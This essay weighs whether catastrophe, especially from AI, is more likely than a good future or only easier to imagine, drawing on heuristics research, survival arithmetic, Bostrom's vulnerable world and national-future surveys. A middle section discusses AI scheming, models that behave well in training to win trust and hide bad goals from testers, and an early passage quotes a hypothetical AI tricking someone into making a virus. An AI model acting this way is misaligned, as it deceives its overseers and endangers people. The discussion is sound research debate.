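# Is catastrophe more likely than a good future, or only easier to imagine?

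## The claim and the questions inside it

Forecasts of humanity's long-run future range from extinction to great and lasting improvement, and people who write about the subject often remark that the bad outcomes are easier to describe. Some see this as a sign that disaster really is more likely, because destroying something is easier than building it. Others attribute it to a quirk of human judgment and want to settle the question by looking at history. The dispute falls within the psychology of judgment and the study of forecasting. It is older than the worry about artificial intelligence (AI), though advanced AI is now its main example.

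An exchange from September 2026 contains most of the dispute. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had just resigned because he thought its work too dangerous, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a story carried by Scripps News, asked how software could physically do this. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, replied that people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run. He said it was "very easy for me to imagine" a system like those now in use tricking a person into building a deadly virus and releasing it, though the system would have to be much smarter and more strategic than it is today, and would have to want to do this.

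Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argued that turning a design into a plague is difficult. He compared it to building with Lego without the instructions. Sequence, temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He also noted that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available online, yet the weapons are not everywhere, which he credits to regulation and law enforcement. He called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) "handwaving", good enough for a debate but not a basis for legislation.

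Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized the general case for AI doom rather than Larsen's virus in particular. She said a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong. She also responded to the idea that AI might seize nuclear weapons, noting that nuclear facilities aren't connected to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in on a USB drive.

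Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects disaster but doesn't rely on a scenario as Larsen did. He told Brown that extinction is the most likely outcome, but he thinks the details hardly matter, because an AI that improved itself would find methods beyond human imagination. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that Coxon wants to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity and finds specific scenarios "very difficult to convey". Sceptics also give weight to what people can imagine. A researcher writing in Scientific American proposed a project around the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. This hypothesis reverses Larsen's remark, and it tests only whether extinction is possible, since a scenario that someone can describe in full may still have a tiny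 chance of happening.

### Four claims

People who argue over a remark like Larsen's may disagree about any of these:

- (a) Catastrophe is easier to imagine than success.
- (b) When people find an event easy to imagine, they give it a higher probability than they otherwise would.
- (c) The forecasts of catastrophe that result are too high.
- (d) Catastrophe is in fact more likely than a very good future.

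Xing uses the Lego comparison to argue that a forecast based on Larsen's picture would be too high. Xing did not estimate the likelihood of catastrophe or of a very good future, so the argument doesn't show which is more likely.

### Doom, hope and the ground between them

A *doom outcome* is a future in which humanity dies out or suffers a comparable loss that it cannot recover from. Surveys use similar wording. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) quotes one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An *irrecoverable catastrophe* is a disaster after which rebuilding is impossible. Any other disaster, however terrible, is a setback. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* gives an example of each. Cyberattacks that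 take down power grids and banks and break the social order would be a setback, provided people could rebuild. "Enfeeblement", in which people gradually cede control to machines until they can no longer shape or even understand their own future, would be a doom outcome if they could never take control back, even if nobody died.

People often ignore this distinction when they quote numbers in public. When people in the field give their "p(doom)", their personal probability of doom, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that specifies neither an event nor a date. The two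 figures therefore don't show which man is more pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that there is no standard method for calculating such a number.

A *hope outcome* is a future much better than the present for people in general. A world in 2100 that is about as good as today's would be neither doom nor hope. Philosophers have sometimes used a higher standard. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) paired existential risk with "existential hope", the chance of something extremely good happening. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. A higher standard makes hope less probable, which can make doom the more likely of the two even when the danger has not changed.

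There is a large middle ground between doom and hope, so doom can be more likely than hope and still be unlikely. If doom has a probability of 10% and hope 5%, doom is twice as likely as hope, but the chance of neither is 85%. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss doom because hope is more likely. If doom has a probability of 30% and hope 50%, a 30% chance of losing everything is still appalling.

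### How people judge a chance, and how to check them

A wedding guest might think the couple has a 20% chance of divorcing within ten years. That is her *judged probability*, the chance a person assigns to an event, and it may differ from the chance the evidence supports.

She may have got there by thinking of friends who have divorced. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973), who also used divorce as an example, named this the *availability heuristic*: judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. *Availability* on Read the Sequences recounts a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, when disease caused about sixteen times as many.

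Or she may have imagined how the marriage would go, to see how easily it ended in quarrels. This is the *simulation heuristic*, judging how likely something is by how easily one can imagine it happening. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) illustrates this kind of imagining with two travellers who reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, while Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both men had expected to miss their planes and both did, but 96% of the students surveyed thought Mr Tees would be more upset, since it is easier to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than thirty.

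A friend who distrusts both methods might look up the share of past marriages that ended within ten years. That share is a *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. He must first choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases to count, such as all marriages in the country or only those of people who married at the same age. Each choice can give a different base rate. The outcome of one marriage will never show whether the guest's 20% was a good estimate, but the outcomes of a hundred couples to whom she gave 20% might. About twenty of those couples should divorce if her estimates have good *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and results.

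Larsen's remark is a simulation of this kind, and a conditional one. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished mental runs that start from realistic conditions from runs that start by assuming some special contingency, and Larsen assumed two, a far more capable system and one that wanted the virus. The chance of extinction by his route is a product of four numbers:

P(system is capable enough) × P(it has such a goal, given that) × P(it tricks someone, given both) × P(the virus gets made and kills everyone, given all three)

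Larsen found the third factor easy to imagine, while Xing's objections are mostly to the fourth. None of the factors can exceed 1, so their product cannot exceed the smallest of them. If the trick would work nine times in ten but the virus would succeed only one time in a hundred, this route to extinction has at most a 1% chance. A full estimate would also have to include other routes. Soares suggested, for example, that a self-improving system might work through an automated laboratory instead of duping a human.

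### Why an easy picture can be a true one

Even if catastrophe is easier to imagine than success, and this ease raises the probability people give it, their forecasts may still be right. Things are often easy to imagine because they are common. Tversky and Kahneman noted when they introduced the availability heuristic that frequent events are generally easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. For example, a commuter on an unreliable railway line can easily picture a late train. If he therefore puts the chance of a delay at 40%, and the train is late on 40% of mornings, his estimate is correct even though he relied on imagination.

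The defence that works for trains is weaker for extinction, because commuters have experienced late trains but nobody has lived through an extinction. Something else must make extinction easy to picture, such as argument, smaller disasters or fiction. Tversky and Kahneman thought many of their readers would have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after a film that showed one vividly.

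The psychology gives reasons to expect errors towards optimism as well as doom. Tversky and Kahneman also cite a 1962 study by Kates of people who manage flood plains, who treated the worst recent flood as the limit of what they needed to worry about. Kates blamed their inability to imagine floods unlike any that had occurred, a failure that makes forecasts of disaster too low. People may overestimate the chance of very good outcomes as well as very bad ones, since they dwell on winning a sweepstake as well as on dying in a plane crash. Kahneman and Tversky also expected the simulation heuristic to make plans look too likely to succeed, though they offered this as a hypothesis in an area that still lacked research.

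Whether forecasts of catastrophe are too high is also a separate question from whether catastrophe is more likely than a good future. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance and a good future 8%, but the evidence supports 5% and 2%. Both forecasts are four times too high, yet catastrophe is still more likely. If the forecaster instead gives catastrophe 10% and the evidence agrees, a good future could still be more likely, with a 40% chance, for example.

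### Two positions, and what could test them

One side holds that people find ruin easier to picture because it is more likely. Its reason is that things can go to ruin in more ways than they can go well, which is roughly the entropy argument that the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes in The Technium's *Embracing the Improbable*.

The other side holds that catastrophe is only easier to imagine. The economist Bryan Caplan argues at Econlib that anyone can invent a nightmare scenario and that forecasters should start from the base rate. The largest disasters have been rare, so the starting estimate should be low.

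In nexxworks' *We need strategic optimism for building a better future*, Kelly says people imagine AI going wrong because that is "just a lot easier". Psychologists can test this by asking people to describe good and bad futures and comparing how quickly, how often and in how much detail they do so. Individual testimony is not enough, since Larsen and Coxon already point in different directions. Brown reports that even Larsen's most optimistic published scenario, with a global agreement on AI and people settling space, ends with machines taking over at some vague point. That fits Kelly's claim, but it is one scenario by one worried author.

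Finding out whether an event seems more probable because it is easy to imagine takes an experiment in which people are randomly assigned to imagine the event or not, and both groups then estimate its chance. Without such an experiment, cause and effect are hard to separate. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* a professor orders five extinction scenarios from the vaguest to the most precise and argues that the more precise ones are also more probable. The detail may have swayed him, or he may have had more detail where he had more evidence. Under bioweapons, for example, he cites Stanford University researchers who used an AI model to synthesise 16 new viruses.

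Even a clean experiment of this sort cannot show that forecasts are too high. If imagining a disaster moves someone from 1% to 4% and the evidence supports 5%, the exercise has improved the forecast. To judge whether forecasts are too high, we need outcomes to compare them with, and for extinction we have almost no useful ones. Humanity's survival through the decade would be compatible with Hubinger's figure, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check it. The evidence has to be indirect, from how well calibrated the same forecasters are on questions that do resolve and from how earlier predictions turned out. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming among the predicted causes of an end to civilisation that has not happened, but grants that each prediction should be evaluated on its own reasoning.

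Three kinds of evidence bear on whether catastrophe is more likely than a good future: theory about how easily complex things break, the historical record, and surveys of forecasters. Each has to cover both outcomes. Counting past disasters without counting past improvements gives only half of the comparison, and so does a survey that asks only about extinction. Surveys also record people's probability estimates, so how much to trust them depends on how well calibrated those people are.

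## Whether destruction being easier than creation makes catastrophe more likely

Kevin Kelly argues from physics that people picture ruin easily because ruin is probable. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and in the universe as a whole it keeps increasing. Kelly, who posted his essay on The Technium in December 2021 and revised it in November 2025, reasons in five steps:

1. Everything wears down, breaks and levels out, so destruction is probable and in the end almost certain.
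2. Order can grow in one place, as it does in living things, but only by using up energy and creating more disorder around it.
3. Any particular piece of order is improbable. Flowers may be common, but the universe could roll its dice a trillion times without producing the same person twice.
4. A good future that has never existed is a particular piece of order, so predicting it is like calling a million tosses of the dice in advance.
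5. People therefore describe the end of the world in detail without trouble, and find it nearly impossible to imagine a plausible future they would want.

Kelly takes the first step as given. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains it in his 2016 essay *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* by counting possible arrangements. Only a tiny share of the ways to arrange the grains of a sand castle look like a castle, so when wind and waves move the grains around, the result is almost never a castle. On this view, things go wrong more often than right because there are many more ways for them to go wrong.

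Pinker treats poverty as the natural condition of humankind and wealth as what needs explaining, but he doesn't conclude that civilisation is about to fall. He warns against reading every unsolved problem as a sign that one's country is heading for disaster. He told The JC that he prefers to call himself a "possibilist" rather than an optimist.

### From a count to a probability

The second law of thermodynamics, as Pinker states it, applies to isolated systems, which take in no energy. The Earth takes in sunlight, and people use energy and information to build and repair things. The law allows a civilisation to become more orderly for as long as its energy supply lasts, so it is no basis for forecasting the next century or the next thousand years.

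There are more ways to arrange bricks as rubble than as a house, but nobody can turn that count into a probability without knowing the process that picks the arrangement. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose a triangle with three equal sides has its corners on a circle, and you pick a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you pick it, even though the possible chords are the same. It is 1/3 if you pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

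Pinker's sand castle also behaves differently once somebody looks after it. Suppose that on any day when the castle is standing, the sea has a chance *d* of wrecking it, and on any day when it is a heap, a child has a chance *r* of rebuilding it. Over a long period the castle must fall about as often as it rises, which gives

share of days standing = *r* / (*r* + *d*)

If *d* is 10% and *r* is 90%, the castle stands nine days in ten, and if the two rates are swapped, it stands one day in ten. Nearly every arrangement of the grains is a heap in both cases, so the ease of destruction matters through the two rates and not through the number of possible heaps. If the child goes home for good, *r* is zero, and once the castle falls it never returns, however small *d* is.

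Kelly's fourth step has a different problem. Any particular future is improbable, whether good or bad. The extinction of humanity by a named virus, from a named laboratory, on a given day, is as unlikely as any detailed picture of a happy 2150. Ruin looks probable beside success partly because people compare a broad category ("everyone dies") with a narrow one ("people live in these cities, under these laws, with these machines"). A fair comparison uses categories of the same breadth. If there are 1,000 detailed good futures with a 0.03% chance each, and ten detailed bad ones with a 1% chance each, then each bad future is more than thirty times as likely as each good one, but the good futures together have a 30% chance and the bad ones 10%.

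Kelly expects things to go on well. In the same essay on The Technium, he calls life a long unbroken chain of improbable events that "will probably keep going". He told Patrick McGraw, in *Kevin Kelly on Why Technology Has a Will*, that most of his optimism "comes from history". So his entropy argument is mainly about why good futures are hard to imagine. Using it to forecast ruin would also require an estimate of how often things break and how often people mend them.

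### Slow growth and fast ruin

Destruction is often quicker than creation as well as easier. The Economist's *A future perfect*, a review of Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, notes that bad things often happen suddenly while good things tend to come in small steps. Ugo Bardi, who teaches physical chemistry at the University of Florence, tried to explain the difference in Resilience's *The Seneca effect* (2011). The name comes from a letter in which the Roman philosopher Seneca complained that things grow slowly but "the way to ruin is rapid".

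Bardi starts with an economy that lives on something it can use up, such as oil. Production depends on how much of the resource remains and on how much capital (wells, machines, the industry as a whole) there is to extract it. Output climbs while capital accumulates, falls as the resource runs low, and traces a symmetric bell. Bardi then adds pollution, a broad term for anything the economy produces that later drains it, including soil erosion, global warming and even war. Capital now changes at the rate

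*k*₁ × resource × capital − *k*₂ × capital × pollution − other losses

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. Pollution feeds on capital, so it can't become large until the economy has. When it does, the drain on capital speeds up, and production falls much faster than it rose.

The historical evidence that decline is generally faster than growth is thin. Bardi cites a 2007 study by Adam Brandt that found no evidence of this in oil-production data. In several regions, decline was slower. Bardi answers that oil companies can move to a new region when costs rise, and that they have not yet had to pay for their pollution. He also cites Rome, which took about seven centuries to peak and three to fall in the west, but he grants that the population data are too poor to show this pattern. The Maya fit his model if soil erosion caused their collapse, though other researchers blame the climate. Soviet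 oil production dropped steeply after its peak but then recovered, which Bardi attributes to outside resources flowing in once Russia joined the world economy.

Bardi's model also makes decline inevitable, because its economy lives on a finite stock that nothing replaces. His equations therefore describe how fast the economy falls, not how likely a fall is, and for some values of the constants the decline is even slower than the growth. The Russian recovery is more useful evidence, since it suggests that recovery depends on what remains to rebuild from. Russia could draw on the rest of the world, but a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected region to help.

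### Losses that growth can repair

In an interview that Vivek Haldar quotes in *Technium*, Kelly calls himself a "protopian", meaning that he expects each year to be slightly better than the last. It is easy to work out whether sudden disasters would undo that progress.

Suppose a society's wealth grows by 2% a year, and every year also brings a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys half of it. Ruin is then far quicker than growth, because a single disaster wipes out what took 35 years to build. To find the long-run trend, take logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition. A year's growth adds ln(1.02), or 0.0198. A disaster subtracts ln(2), or 0.693, and since it comes in one year out of a hundred on average, it costs 0.0069 a year. The mean growth in log wealth is

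0.0198 − 0.0069 = 0.0129

and wealth doubles in about 0.693 / 0.0129 ≈ 54 years instead of 35. Disasters slow the growth without reversing it. After a century with no disaster the society would be about 7.2 times as rich as at the start, and after a century with one disaster, the average number, 3.6 times. It takes three disasters in the century to leave people poorer than they began, and the chance of three or more is only about 8%.

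Different numbers can give the opposite result. If the chance of losing half of all wealth rose from 1% to about 2.9% a year, disasters would cancel growth completely. If the chance stayed at 1% but each disaster destroyed 90% of wealth, the trend would be a decline of about 0.3% a year. So we have to consider how often disasters happen and how much they destroy, as well as how fast, and only the historical record can provide real rates of collapse and recovery. The calculation also breaks down if a disaster destroys everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no rate of growth can make up for the loss.

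### Losses that nothing can repair

An irrecoverable catastrophe needs a different calculation because it can happen only once. If its chance is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A constant risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 90% chance of avoiding it for a century and a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand years. After about 690 years, it is more likely than not to have happened.

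That outcome depends on the risk staying constant. Each row below starts from the same 0.1% a year.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Halves each century | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Doubles each century | 90% | 4% | almost 0% |

If the risk of catastrophe halves each century, the yearly risks add up to about 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on towards a total of 20%. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about e^(−0.2), or 82%.

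Long-run survival is possible only if the risk of extinction per century falls fast enough for its total over all centuries to stay finite. If the risk were 10% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, the total would grow without limit. Extinction would eventually be certain, although its probability would take more than 50,000 years to reach 50%.

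A society can face both kinds of loss. Suppose the growing society described earlier also has a separate 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and a hope outcome means that people end up at least three times as rich. This is a crude measure, since wealth is only one part of a good life. After a century, the chance of doom is about 10% and the chance of hope is about 67%. Hope is almost seven times as likely as doom, even though ruin is sudden, building is slow and extinction is final. If the risk of extinction stays constant for a thousand years, doom becomes more likely than hope.

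In every row of the table, destruction is equally quick and final, yet the chance of surviving a thousand years ranges from almost nothing to 82%. The relative ease of destruction therefore matters less than whether people can recover from a loss and whether the risk of an irrecoverable one rises or falls. The best modern versions of the argument give specific reasons to expect an irrecoverable loss or a rising risk.

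### Inventions that nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

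Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

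He describes four ways this could happen:

- A technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery.
- Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause destruction, for instance because whichever country strikes first with nuclear weapons escapes retaliation.
- Very many people each have an incentive to do a little harm, and the total is devastating, as it would be if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases.
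- A technology carries a hidden danger that nobody notices in time.

An easily made bomb is dangerous partly because so many people could make it. If one person in a million would use such a weapon and a thousand people are able to make it, the chance that any of them would use it is about 0.1%. If 100 million people are able to make it, about a hundred of them would use it, and police would have to stop them all to prevent an attack.

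Bostrom illustrates hidden dangers with two cases from the early nuclear age. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that it would not, and were right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons (range 4 to 8), but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation. These cases show that experts can miss such dangers, but two calculations can't establish how often they do.

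Bostrom doesn't claim that his hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Either would be among the worst events in history but well short of extinction, and if people could rebuild, it would be a setback and not a doom outcome. He mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes but leaves it aside for most of the paper.

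The urn does give a reason to fear a rising risk, since more research means more draws. But people can choose what to look for, and some inventions protect against others. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when a defence becomes affordable, and he lists better policing and global governance among the ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Natural barriers may also help. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the weapons. Eric Xing relies on a similar barrier when he replies to Thomas Larsen that a design for a plague is a long way from a plague. Bostrom would answer that we are lucky to have such barriers, and that another technology might lack them.

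### Attack and defence

The comparison between destroyers and defenders also has a mathematical form. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to the balance between attack and defence when both sides invest more. They start from a function *F*(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. One of their measures of the balance is

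*D* / (the smallest *A* that gives the attacker a chosen level of success)

and a larger number means an easier attack. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the measure is 1/3. Suppose the defender then spends $2 million and the attacker needs $8 million. The measure drops to 1/4, and the balance has moved towards defence although both sides are better armed.

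In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of land invasions and of cyberattacks through unknown software flaws, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Early on, the attacker uses new resources to find gaps that the defender hasn't covered, but eventually the defender covers nearly all of them. They give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany avoided in the Second World War by going through Belgium. Cost was one reason France didn't extend the line, so the defence might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

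In software, the attacker's advantage can grow and then shrink as both sides get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other. The attacker can use a flaw only if he has found it and the defender has not, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is 10%, nine flaws are open to attack on average. At 50% the average is 25, and at 90% it is nine again. A simpler account of the idea in War on the Rocks ends with the defender finding every flaw, so the attacker has none to use.

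The limit may be a long way off if one open flaw is enough to do the damage. In the same example, when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the chance that at least one is open is still 63%. At 99.9%, it falls to about 10%. Stronger defence can eventually win, but against the worst kinds of attack it has to be almost perfect, and the world must survive the years before it is.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. Other writers doubt that a technology has a fixed balance between offence and defence at all. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that strategy and politics largely decide the outcome, and that even defensive weapons, such as missile interceptors, can make war more likely. It treats biotechnology as a partial exception, which matters here because a pathogen is one of the few weapons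 that might kill everyone.

Past technology offers some reassurance. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that computer security and biosecurity have changed enormously in the last century without a substantial shift towards attack. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict, part of the evidence in that debate, don't measure the balance between offense and defense. That seems right, because peace can result from attack being difficult, but also from potential attackers fearing retaliation or having nothing to gain.

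Easier attack does not always make states worse off either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they must then spend heavily on deterrence and their wars are large. When attack has a big advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. This result offers little reassurance about extinction, since it depends on wars that end and leave both states able to carry on.

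### Counting the goals an AI could have

Some people make an argument about AI that resembles the entropy argument. They reason that most possible goals leave no place for human beings, so an AI whose goal isn't exactly right will probably have one that is bad for us. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarises the thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in similar terms. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems trained with methods like today's to develop preferences very unlike human ones and, once powerful enough, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

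Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, gives a more careful version of the argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that has its own plans and behaves well during training so that people will trust it. A schemer with almost any long-term goal could earn the rewards that training gives for good behaviour, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do as well. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so, other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, which is only that the possibility of a schemer deserves real weight because training could produce one in many ways.

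Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered Carlsmith with a parody of his reasoning. A neural network trained on examples could in principle memorise them and do anything at all on new cases. Of the functions that fit the examples, far more fail on new cases than succeed. By Carlsmith's reasoning, training should therefore nearly always produce a network that has only memorised. They applied this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after seeing 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The share of fitting functions that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet such networks do learn to solve new problems.

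Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, while an ordinary network in the same work scored 98.5% on new examples. The bad networks were often close neighbours of the good ones that ordinary training finds. Bad networks therefore exist, and ordinary training must be avoiding them. Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any. Under that principle, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as Bertrand's chords show.

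Commenters on the essay, among them Evan Hubinger, tried to repair the argument by counting the possible settings of the numbers inside a network instead of counting functions. Training adjusts those numbers, and many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. One should therefore expect networks to cope with new cases, as they do, and the parody fails. One can then weight goals by simplicity too and still find that most of the weight falls on goals that nobody wanted.

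A sceptical commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by probability. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The commenter also mentioned an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. As people worried about AI would expect, the AI learned the wrong goal, which was to go right instead of to collect the coin. But the problem went away when the researchers moved the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training games.

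Belrose and Pope's analogy between scheming and memorisation is weakest here, because scheming is harder to correct. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new ones, but a capable schemer would get those right too as part of its plan, so testers couldn't tell it from an honest model by its good performance. The objection applies only if the AI already has a bad goal and the skill to hide it, though. Hiding a goal takes extra computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its false story, and training may favour models that don't need that extra computation.

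Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody can't support so low a number, since refuting one argument for scheming isn't evidence that scheming won't happen. They also briefly give reasons to think scheming is unlikely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it was no longer being tested. These are reasonable grounds for lowering an estimate, but they seem too weak to justify one as low as 0.1%.

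In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument for doom with the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because nearly all possible proteins fail. But evolution makes small changes to what already works rather than searching at random, and working proteins resemble one another. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy. AI developers also start from existing systems and from data that people produced. Gyges grants that they might still cause a disaster through carelessness, for example by misjudging how large a step they have taken.

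*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that a count is some evidence, but says the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how engineers train a system. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Natural selection still produces legs quite readily. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to design a training process that makes AI systems spare humanity as reliably as evolution gives clever animals legs.

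## Which futures people find easier to imagine

Psychologists have tested a narrower version of Kevin Kelly's claim that ruin is easy to imagine and a good future nearly impossible. In an event-fluency task, a person gets a fixed time, often one minute, to list as many good future events as she can, and the same time to list bad ones. If she lists more bad events than good ones, the bad ones came to her more easily. Andrew MacLeod and other clinical psychologists developed the method in the 1990s to look for signs of anxiety and depression in how people think about their own lives.

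In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar (2018) extended the task from people's lives to their countries. Across all their studies, they asked 691 participants to list things they were excited or worried about. Americans listed more good events than bad for themselves, but more bad than good for the United States. Canadians showed the same pattern, and it held whether people thought about next week, next year or five to ten years ahead.

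In a study by Deng and colleagues, Americans were again hopeful about their own futures and gloomy about their country's. These views fit together awkwardly, as the researchers point out in *Self-Positivity Bias Strong in US, Absent in China*, because a country's future is bound to affect the lives of the people in it.

For *How we have fallen* (2019), Yamashiro and Roediger asked 2,000 Americans about the past as well as the future. Participants named events that brought the United States into being, events that every American should remember, and events they were excited or worried about in the country's future. The founding events were strongly positive and the future events mostly negative, and the two psychologists took this as a sign that Americans hold an unspoken story of national decline. In an earlier conference abstract, *Emotional Trajectories in Collective Memory and Collective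 Future Thought* (2018), they had reported that the decline was steeper among conservatives. A French team later found the same pattern in France. But people feel some pressure to remember their country's founding fondly, so starting the comparison there may exaggerate the decline.

### The counts in a bad year

Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, asked about the past in general instead. Each participant had one minute for each of eight lists: good and bad events, past and future, for themselves and for their country. The first study ran in March and April 2020, just as the first COVID-19 lockdowns began, with 435 Americans and 477 Britons. On average they listed this many events:

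| Subject of the list | Good events | Bad events |
|---|---|---|
| Own past | 4.05 | 3.19 |
| Own future | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| United States, past | 2.58 | 3.69 |
| United States, future | 2.04 | 2.99 |
| Britain, past | 2.47 | 3.02 |
| Britain, future | 1.64 | 2.86 |

In both countries, people came up with clearly more bad events than good ones. It is less clear that they see their country's future as worse than its past. Among Britons, the gap between bad and good events was about twice as large for the future as for the past. Among Americans, 41% of past events and 39% of future events were good, a difference that could easily be chance.

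People were also less positive than usual about their own futures. The 912 participants directly mentioned the virus or the pandemic at least 950 times. The researchers think the pandemic is the most likely reason, but they can't confirm it because they have no comparable data from before 2020.

In April 2022, when most restrictions had ended, they repeated the study with 101 people, 78 of them British. Averaged across past and future, participants listed 4.16 bad national events and 2.69 good ones. They listed 1.89 more bad events than good ones for the country's future, and 1.06 more for its past. For their own futures, participants still listed roughly as many good events as bad ones.

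People in these samples could still think of good things that might happen to their country, though fewer of them, so Kelly's "nearly impossible" is too strong for events of this kind.

### Where the tilt disappears

In two studies, Americans did not imagine their country's future as more negative than positive. Topcu and Hirst (2020) asked people to list events from the next 1 to 50 years of American history and got a neutral result. In *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought*, Yao, Multhaup and Salter (2025) gave 862 Americans and 686 people in mainland China four minutes to list events in their country's future. Participants then rated how positive and how negative each event was, and the researchers counted an event as positive if its positive rating was higher than its negative one. About half of the Americans' events were positive, compared with around nine in ten of the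 Chinese participants' events.

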